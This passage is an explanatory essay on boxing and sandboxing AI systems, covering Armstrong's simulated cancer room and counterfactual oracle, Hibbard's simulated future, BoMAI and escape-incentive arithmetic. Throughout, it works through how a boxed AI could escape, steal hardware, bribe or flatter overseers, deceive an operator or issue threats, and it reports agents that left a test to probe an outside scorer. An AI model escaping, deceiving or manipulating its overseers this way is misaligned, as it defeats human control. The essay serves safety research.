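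*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* proposes raising a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they reasonably believe they are human. This proposal also relies on false beliefs about the world, but it does not limit the AIs' goals. An AI that discovered the truth might well care about the outside world, whereas an AI whose goal is about the grid would have no reason to.

### Helpers that are not certain

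An AI in the grid might build other agents to help find the answer. One player warned that these agents might not share the AI's certainty or its goal. They could work out that their world is probably a simulation and use that knowledge to overthrow the AI.

The AI is poorly equipped to prevent a helper it creates from escaping. Suppose it can choose between a helper that solves a problem with probability 0.90 and considers only one universe, and another that solves it with probability 0.91 and considers many. A good general learner is more likely to consider many universes. People outside would readily accept the lower probability to avoid a helper that might look for a way out. The AI assigns escape a probability of zero, so it picks the better problem solver. It would guard against a helper that might spoil the answer, but not against one that delivered the answer and then escaped.

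Harm could also occur inside the sandbox. A player suggested that the AI might create many variants of itself, some of them conscious, which would suffer if the question turned out to have no answer. When someone asked why consciousness would be useful to an intelligent agent that hadn't evolved, the reply was that an AI that doesn't care about consciousness could produce it by accident.

### A room that exists only as a model

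Armstrong's *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* describes a sandbox with more practical uses than the Game of Life. He imagines an extremely detailed model of a sealed room that holds one person with advanced cancer and enough food, air and entertainment for a month. The room might also contain programmable surgical tools, equipment for mixing chemicals and a loudspeaker. The AI can send commands into the model and receive information from it, but its preferences concern only what happens inside the model. Nothing exists in the model outside the room, so the room doesn't need to be cut off from the rest of a universe, as an ordinary box tries to do with a computer.

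The AI's task is to bring about a state in which the person is alive and free of cancer. Armstrong expects it to begin by killing the patient, because the definition of "alive and not having cancer" will have a loophole. People can then tighten the definition, restore the room and try again. After a few rounds, they study how the AI succeeded and try to adapt the method to real patients. They can also vary the cancer and require a treatment that works in every case.

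The AI must not care about later runs either, or it could use one run to prepare for the next. Armstrong suggests resetting it, making it discount the future heavily, or adding one of his barriers against acausal trade. He also worries that the AI might create a general intelligence inside the room. He would ask the AI afterward whether one had appeared rather than forbid this, because a ban would lead the AI to look for a loophole in the definition. The AI has no reason to mislead anyone about whether one appeared. If one had, he would change the room and run it again.

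If the model is as good as Armstrong assumes, the patient may be conscious. A commenter called the setup a very good torture chamber. Armstrong replied that he hadn't yet considered this. He said that painful death was possible but deliberate torture unlikely, and that safer examples surely exist.

An AI with no goals outside its model has no motive to harm real people, but its answers can still harm them. In the later essay, Armstrong imagines asking for a cure for flu and getting a virus that makes people almost immune. People test it, find that it works and release it, but a few years later it kills everyone, which also eliminates flu. The danger is greatest when the model resembles the real world, but so is the chance of a useful answer. Armstrong would therefore also use simpler models. For example, an AI could search a library of drugs for those that bind to a certain protein in the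 model, and chemists could test its best 1,000 suggestions.

Armstrong thinks the full version needs something like a complete emulation of a human brain, and he considers the use of cruder models of a person an unsolved problem. He also warns against testing an AI in a virtual world and then releasing it because it behaved well there.

### More hardware for a better answer

Let $x$ be a list of commands to the sealed room, and let $M(x)$ be what the model does in response. The AI looks for the list with the highest $U(M(x))$. More hardware can't change the value of any list, but it can help the AI find a better one.

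Suppose the best list the AI can find on its own computer cures the patient with probability 0.6, and the best it could find with a stolen data center would do so with probability 0.95. If the AI can choose only between lists, stealing a data center isn't an option. If it also chooses how to search, and judges each way of searching by the list it will end up with, it has a motive to steal one, because doing so raises the probability of a cure by 0.35. A commenter compared the sealed room to "a really really big formal math problem" and the AI to existing planning software, which only searches through lists. But a more capable planner would probably have to decide how to use its computing resources, which are in the real world.

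cousin_it's design deals with this better, because the AI is part of the grid. A faster computer gets to tick 1,000 sooner but finds the same pattern there. Armstrong moves in the same direction by suggesting that a smaller agent should operate the room, with limits on its memory and speed that are themselves part of the model. Ultimately, he would like to put the whole AI inside.

Armstrong had also tried having the AI look for the best action that one particular machine, A, could compute. If the AI knows that it is machine A, it can assume that A can compute anything it works out. Adding hardware to itself would spoil that assumption, so it shouldn't want to. But the same reasoning gives it a motive to stop anyone else from modifying it, which turns a goal about computation into an interest in protecting a physical machine. Armstrong rejected the idea for this reason.

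### When the model takes input from reality

A commenter objected that because people keep changing Armstrong's room between runs, the AI might decide that the only way to truly cure its patients is to take over the real world and stop people from giving them cancer. Armstrong answered that this is why the AI's motive must refer entirely to the model, and why the AI should be reset between runs. The commenter replied that the AI's motives will include reality for as long as reality affects the model.

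The commenter's example is an AI that wants to win an online shooting game against real people. Suppose the AI wins half its games by playing well, and would win 90 percent if it looked up its opponents and upset them with embarrassing facts about their families. The 0.4 increase in its probability of winning gives it a motive to invade their privacy, even though its goal concerns only the game.

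The sealed room differs from this game if nothing enters the model once a run begins. The game's outcome depends on the players' moves as well as the AI's, so it has the form $M(x, r)$, where $r$ comes from reality. In the room as Armstrong describes it, the outcome is just $M(x)$. If people give the patient a different cancer, they create a new model, and the value of every list in the old one stays the same. The objection therefore applies to games with live players but not to a finished model, provided the AI's goal is defined in terms of that model and not whichever one the computer is running.

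People would be tempted to add an input later. Another commenter suggested pausing the simulation whenever it strays beyond well-understood science, running a real experiment, and feeding the result back in. That would make a better artificial scientist, but the laboratory's result would then be an $r$. If the AI's treatment works in the model only when a real test tube turns blue, an AI that understood this would have a motive to make the tube turn blue, perhaps by misleading the technician.

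Critics also doubted that an AI with an unchangeable model could be very capable. One thought it couldn't invent anything, because a new tool wouldn't be in its model. Others answered that a model containing the laws of physics already covers every tool those laws allow. A harder objection is that the room is too large for the AI to represent in full all at once, so it needs a smaller model of the unchangeable one. If it learns by revising the smaller model, someone would have to prove that no revision ever refers to anything outside the room.

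### Hibbard's simulated future

Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes a sandbox for finding out what an AI would do before anyone builds it. A learning program watches people, objects and many safe AIs of roughly human ability that talk to those people. From this history $h$ it picks the program $q$ that best explains what it saw:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\,4^{-|q|}$$

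Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce the history, and $|q|$ is the length of $q$ in bits. Each extra bit divides the score by 4, so a longer program scores higher only if it gives the history a much higher probability. Hibbard reports a proof that the learner will accurately report its model and take no other action.

The design under study then acts in a simulation based on that model. Its utility function refers to the simulated environment and gives zero utility to anything after a set end time. Users look at the results only after the run ends. They can zoom and move through time, as with a weather simulation. They see the future that the AI expects to satisfy its goal, which may differ from what would really happen.

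The end time distorts the AI's behavior in the last part of the run. An AI that would plant trees for a benefit 30 years later has no reason to plant any in the last 30 years. Someone who wants to study the next 50 years should therefore run the simulation for at least 80.

Since the model comes from the real world, it may include the fact that people have built this system. The AI could then infer that it is in a simulation. Hibbard imagines it leaving users a written offer in the simulated world, promising to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favor. He therefore adds the end time and has users wait, so that the AI has nothing left to gain by the time anyone reads the offer.

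The bribe makes sense only if the goal is about the running simulation. If the goal were about the mathematical model, a user who altered the simulation would be running a different model, and the AI would gain nothing.

Hibbard finds it hard to see why an AI in one run would try to influence a later run, but says he hasn't completely resolved these issues. Non-causal decision theories suggest one possible reason. Suppose identical AIs run one after another, and each gets 0.6 in an ordinary simulation and 0.9 in one that bribed users have made easier. A bribe can help only the next AI, so an agent that uses causal decision theory doesn't offer one. An agent that uses updateless decision theory compares policies instead. If every AI leaves a bribe for the next, each one after the first gets 0.9 instead of 0.6, and this gain of 0.3 gives a later AI a motive to follow the policy. Armstrong's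 barrier against acausal trade is meant to remove motives like this, but Hibbard's end time doesn't remove them.

In Hibbard's view, the greatest risk is that users will be tempted to modify the system so that it acts in the real world on their behalf.

### Scores kept outside the sandbox

Developers usually evaluate AI agents with a score that a separate program calculates and records outside the sandbox. In a report for the AI evaluation organization METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents had left an isolated test and attacked an outside company, seemingly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to take the answers. Cotra said the agents turned to the scorer even after finding the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

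This is how an agent that cares about a recorded score would behave. An agent that wanted only the answers could have stopped once it had them. The sandbox made the scorer harder to reach but didn't remove the reason to reach it. The incident is evidence that an agent whose task is inside a sandbox can still have a motive to act outside it when the score is there. It doesn't test cousin_it's or Armstrong's design, because nobody had given these agents a goal about a mathematical structure.

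It is hard to train an AI to have the safer kind of goal, which is to value the abstract structure itself rather than the computer's memory or log. As long as the AI can't affect anything outside the sandbox and the equipment works, an answer that is correct in the structure is also correct in memory and in the log. An AI that values any one of the three gets the same rewards, so the rewards can't favor the structure over the log. A developer could separate them by giving the AI a chance to edit the log and penalizing it if it does. But that penalty is another recorded score, and the AI might learn only to avoid edits that someone will notice.

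## What a box adds

A confined goal gives an AI no reason to act outside its sandbox, and a box makes it harder for the AI to do so if it has a reason anyway. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on AIs that only answer questions, calls these approaches motivational control and capability control. It describes further research on capability control as less promising, because people probably already know how to do it. It still recommends using both, since an imperfect box can still be useful.

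### When a boxed AI prefers to leave

A box can also affect an AI's motives, because trying to leave is a gamble. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines a young AI deciding whether to try to escape. It thinks that if it tries, it has an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 percent chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates instead, it gets a reward.

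Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The AI prefers to leave when

$$p\,U_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{failure}} > U_{\text{stay}}$$

Suppose an AI with an ordinary goal values success at 1, failure at 0 and staying at 0.9. The left side is then $p$, the chance of success, so the AI tries to leave only if $p$ is above 0.9. A stronger box lowers $p$, and a better life inside raises the value of staying.

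For a causal reasoner with a creation goal, all three values are 1. The left side is $p + (1 - p) = 1$, which equals the right side, so the AI has no motive to leave or to stay, even if the door is open.

| Goal | Success | Failure | Staying | Prefers to leave if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | $p$ is above 0.9 |
| Creation goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Creation goal and a slight liking for paperclips | 1,001 | 1 | 1.01 | $p$ is above 0.00001 |

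The AI in the last row gets a millionth of a unit from each paperclip. It could make a billion outside the box and 10,000 inside. It risks little by trying to leave, because it would lose only the 10,000 if it were shut down. The box would have to keep its chance of escaping below 1 in 100,000, which makes this AI much harder to contain than the one with the ordinary goal.

Salamon hopes people could make deals with some boxed AIs. Suppose an AI wants copies of a particular genome, but only up to a certain number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 percent chance of getting all of it.

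The deal depends on the AI trusting people to keep their promise. If the AI in the first row gives this only a 0.8 probability, and a broken promise is worth 0, staying is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An 80 percent chance of success is then enough to make it leave. As an AI becomes more capable, its chance of success rises, but people may not get any better at keeping promises. Salamon therefore wouldn't want to rely on this scheme. People can't make such a deal with an AI that has a pure creation goal, because they have nothing to offer that it values.

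### The box in the 2011 design

If the 2011 design works as intended and the AI is a causal reasoner, the AI has no motive to act, so the box only limits what it does at random or out of habit. For example, the AI that picked actions at random had an 88 percent chance of opening a dam's floodgates, and disconnecting the computer from the dam cuts that chance to zero.

If an AI's tie-breaking rule has given it a random goal, or training has left it with habits of pursuing goals, it may try to leave the box, which makes it harder to contain.

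The box is also temporary, since according to the entry in *The Friendly AI Game*, it isn't expected to hold a superhuman AI. Most of a weak AI's random actions would do little damage even without a box, but any plan a superhuman AI picks at random could be dangerous.

If the AI is still a causal reasoner by then, neither its goal nor the box restrains it. Conitzer's nested sandboxes also allow for a breakout, but in that design the AI breaks out to reach a shutdown button it wants to press.

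### A sealed room with a short-sighted AI

Salamon also considers an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, which would take longer than a second. The difficulty is defining a second. If the AI measures time by a clock, it might tamper with the clock. With a sturdier definition, it might try to invent a time machine.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that relies on a door instead of a clock. Boxed Myopic (short-sighted) AI, or BoMAI, is a reinforcement learner that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges.

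The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If someone presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. After the operator leaves, the next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI picks the model of the world, $\hat\nu$, that is most probable given everything it has seen. It then chooses the policy

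$$\pi_i^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of steps and $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$. The sum stops at the end of the episode. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then every reward in the sum is fixed.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 at each. If the door opens after step 40, BoMAI loses 60 × 0.8 = 48 in reward and gains nothing, however much it could achieve outside. An ordinary box only makes an escape less likely to succeed, whereas this setup makes even a successful escape worth less than staying.

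BoMAI still has motives inside the room. If the operator smells smoke at step 40 and asks whether to leave, BoMAI would lose 48 in reward by truthfully answering "yes". A designer could reduce this problem by having the operator enter one reward for the whole episode, since BoMAI would then gain nothing by prolonging it.

In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses BoMAI's text. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability falls toward zero over time. This lets BoMAI explore without trying unfamiliar actions of its own. Cohen and colleagues prove that it will eventually collect at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do much better.

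### What the theorem requires

BoMAI has to learn that events outside can't affect its reward. Suppose it considers one model in which the reward is the number the operator types, and another in which it is the number the computer's memory eventually contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But under the second, events after the door opens could still change the reward, so BoMAI would have a motive to influence them. The same problem arose with the abstract structure and the log, where the rewards were consistent with either goal.

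Cohen and colleagues give BoMAI a prior that favors models in which outside events don't affect the current episode's rewards. Each model is a program that can use $\ell$ cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior probability is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode and updates it afterward needs memory only for the room. A model in which outside events alter the current rewards must also track those events. If that takes 20 extra cells, the model starts out about a million times less probable when $\beta$ is 0.5, and $10^{20}$ times less probable when $\beta$ is 0.1.

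They call a model benign if the rewards in it track something that BoMAI's actions in that episode can't influence by way of the outside world. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left(\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign for all } i > i_0\right) = 1$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model BoMAI picks for episode $i$. By making $\beta$ small enough, the designers can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like that BoMAI will plan with a benign model in every episode after some point.

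The theorem depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the possibilities BoMAI considers include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. In practice, BoMAI would have to consider an enormous set of programs, including a simulation of the whole world, so no real computer could run it. The second is that any model that is very accurate but not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

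BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes very accurate. If the penalty for memory is severe enough, the model will probably also end up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Accurate models that aren't benign all use more memory than that, so the chosen model must be benign, which completes the proof.

The evidence for the memory assumption is limited. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs that scored above the median on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of reinforcement learners, those for larger environments used more memory. They offer this as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. The finding shows that larger environments tend to need more memory, but not that every accurate model with the wrong idea of reward needs more.

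The theorem also does not establish when BoMAI becomes safe, and a severe penalty could delay that point. Suppose the accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, and each episode provides evidence that favors it by ten to one. The accurate model would overtake the crude one after about 300 episodes with $\beta$ at 0.5, but only after 1,000 with the more severe penalty of $\beta$ at 0.1.

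For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument, which they call hand-waving. BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor could teach it this through repetition. Because it never observes the outside world directly, it should learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the world outside. That order seems likely for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, but less likely for one built from a language model, which would already know a lot about the outside world when the door first closed.

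### Deception and threats

BoMAI has a motive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this but don't consider it dangerous, because people can find the fault and try again. For example, a team that has learned why one proposal failed could ask for another, then ask in the next episode for the best argument against it, and the team would get better at judging proposals with each round.

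This works if the team finds the fault before it does serious harm. Engineers can learn from a bridge design that fails in a computer test. But a drug that seems to work for five years and then causes cancer may harm millions of people before anyone returns to the room. BoMAI would have no motive to cause or prevent that harm.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it high rewards. It would have no reason to call off the damage afterward, since it doesn't care about that world. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. The operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing, so the threat wouldn't be credible. They add that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat BoMAI could make.

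The reply seems right about open threats, but its remedy is for the operator to do nothing with what BoMAI wrote, which keeps the operator safe from the output but also prevents any use of it. In an ordinary episode BoMAI would make no threat, so the operator would have no such warning and would presumably want to act on the answer.

### An oracle that is right when nobody reads it

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the motive to persuade the reader. After the oracle gives an answer, a chance event decides whether anyone sees it. Suppose that 1 percent of the time, a machine hides the answer, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The other 99 percent of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of 0 whatever it wrote. The oracle's expected reward is therefore

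$$0.01 \times E(\text{accuracy} \mid \text{nobody reads the answer})$$

Only unread answers count toward the oracle's score, and they can't influence anyone. The oracle therefore does best by answering as if nobody will read what it writes, much as Armstrong's indifferent AI plans as if the explosives will never go off.

For example, a regulator might ask whether a bank will fail this year. If nobody sees a forecast, the bank has an 80 percent chance of surviving. A forecast of failure would frighten the bank's customers into withdrawing their money and come true 99 percent of the time, while a forecast of survival would come true 85 percent of the time. An oracle that earns reward whenever it is right would predict failure and cause it. The counterfactual oracle would predict survival, because the bank has an 80 percent chance of surviving and a 20 percent chance of failing if nobody sees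 the forecast.

BoMAI's answers have to be convincing because its reward comes from a person who has just read them, whereas the counterfactual oracle has to be right because its reward depends on the facts. But a machine must be able to check the oracle's answer later without anyone having acted on it. That suits forecasts better than research proposals, which people have to read and carry out before anyone can tell whether they were good. The oracle also learns slowly, because 1,000 questions yield only about ten scored answers.

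The box has a different purpose in each design. BoMAI gets all its rewards before the door of its box opens. The counterfactual oracle has to wait for events outside, so it would have a motive to make its forecast come true if it could affect those events other than through its answer. Its box must therefore ensure that the answer is its only output.

### Whether an AI could link separate episodes

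BoMAI treats earlier episodes as fixed and predicts what each action would lead to from there. It therefore reasons like a CDT agent, and the safety theorem covers only this kind of reasoning. An AI with another decision theory might have a reason to benefit itself in other episodes, as the AIs in Hibbard's simulation might have had a reason to leave bribes for one another.

Suppose an AI in BoMAI's room expects a total reward of 60 from each episode. By giving up 5, it could flatter the operator in a way that adds 30 to the next episode. A causal reasoner doesn't do this, because it would reduce the current episode's reward from 60 to 55. A UDT agent compares policies that apply to every episode. If it always flatters the operator, each episode after the first is worth 60 − 5 + 30 = 85, which is 25 more than if it never does. So even though it cares only about the current episode, it has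 a reason to influence what the operator thinks after the operator leaves the room.

An EDT agent's choice depends on its memory. If it remembers the previous episode, it already knows whether it flattered the operator then, so it would learn nothing new by flattering the operator now and would lose 5. But suppose the designers erase its memory after each episode, and it assigns probability 0.95 to having made the same choice last time. Flattery is then worth 60 − 5 + 0.95 × 30 = 83.5, and no flattery is worth 60 + 0.05 × 30 = 61.5.

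*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting an AI after each run because this prevents some kinds of long-term plan. For an EDT agent, a reset could create a motive for such a plan, such as flattering the operator over many runs. The motive would disappear if the agent could tell from the operator's manner whether it had used flattery before.

Using a new operator for each episode, who has never spoken to the others, would break the link for both agents. But the reply about deception relies on operators learning from earlier episodes, and whatever they learn could also carry BoMAI's influence from one episode to the next.

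A counterfactual oracle that uses UDT has a similar motive. Suppose its honest forecasts score 0.5 on average when nobody reads them. It could slant each answer so that people who read it make the next question easier. If slanting loses 0.1 in accuracy and the easier question adds 0.3, the policy averages about 0.7 in the cases that are scored. A causal reasoner answering a single question would see only the loss of 0.1.

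### How much a safe channel can carry

People build an oracle or a BoMAI to get answers that they can use outside the box. *Boxed AI*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, says the central difficulty of boxing is that the channel must not let the AI manipulate its operators but must still carry information important enough to change larger events. The article's example is a system that reports whether theorems that people choose in advance have proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics. Those reports might be safe to get, but the article identifies no way to save the world with them.

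That is a very high standard. A reliable list of proven theorems would be valuable to mathematicians even if it didn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI. But the example shows how much a designer may have to give up.

Limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" narrows the channel to at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, per answer. A page of English text contains very roughly 2,000 bits, so someone would need at least about 1,260 such answers to get a one-page plan. That many answers would also give the oracle enough capacity to send a page of its own choosing, so the limit protects people most when they ask few questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also points out that a narrow channel doesn't stop an oracle from influencing people through the content of its answers.

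Checking the answers involves a similar sacrifice. The paper suggests asking only questions that people could solve with enough time, and then testing a random sample of the answers. The testers should choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. If 1 percent of its answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 1,000 would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Finding none would therefore be good evidence about the kind of question in the sample, but weaker evidence about questions that people could never solve, for which they most need a superhuman AI.

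Still, the paper gives a reason to accept an oracle's limits. Groups with opposing values would want very different things from an AI that acts in the world, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Its designers would not have to settle which group is right.

A wider output channel doesn't make a causal reasoner with a creation goal more useful. People could read everything it writes without risking deliberate manipulation, but they would have no reason to expect it to answer their question.

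If a harmless AI produces something valuable, other people may want to copy it. In *The Friendly AI Game*, the user Giles raised this objection to every "wimpy" AI, such as one that only outputs a correct proof of a particular theorem. In Giles's scenario, the AI impresses a community so much that they set out to build their own version without the boring safety features.

Keeping the results secret might help, but it would prevent most people from using them. Giles's objection is weaker if other developers would have built such an AI anyway. It is stronger if they had doubted it was possible, because a successful demonstration would remove that doubt even if its makers never released the design. An AI that did nothing in its box would be much less likely to lead others to copy it.
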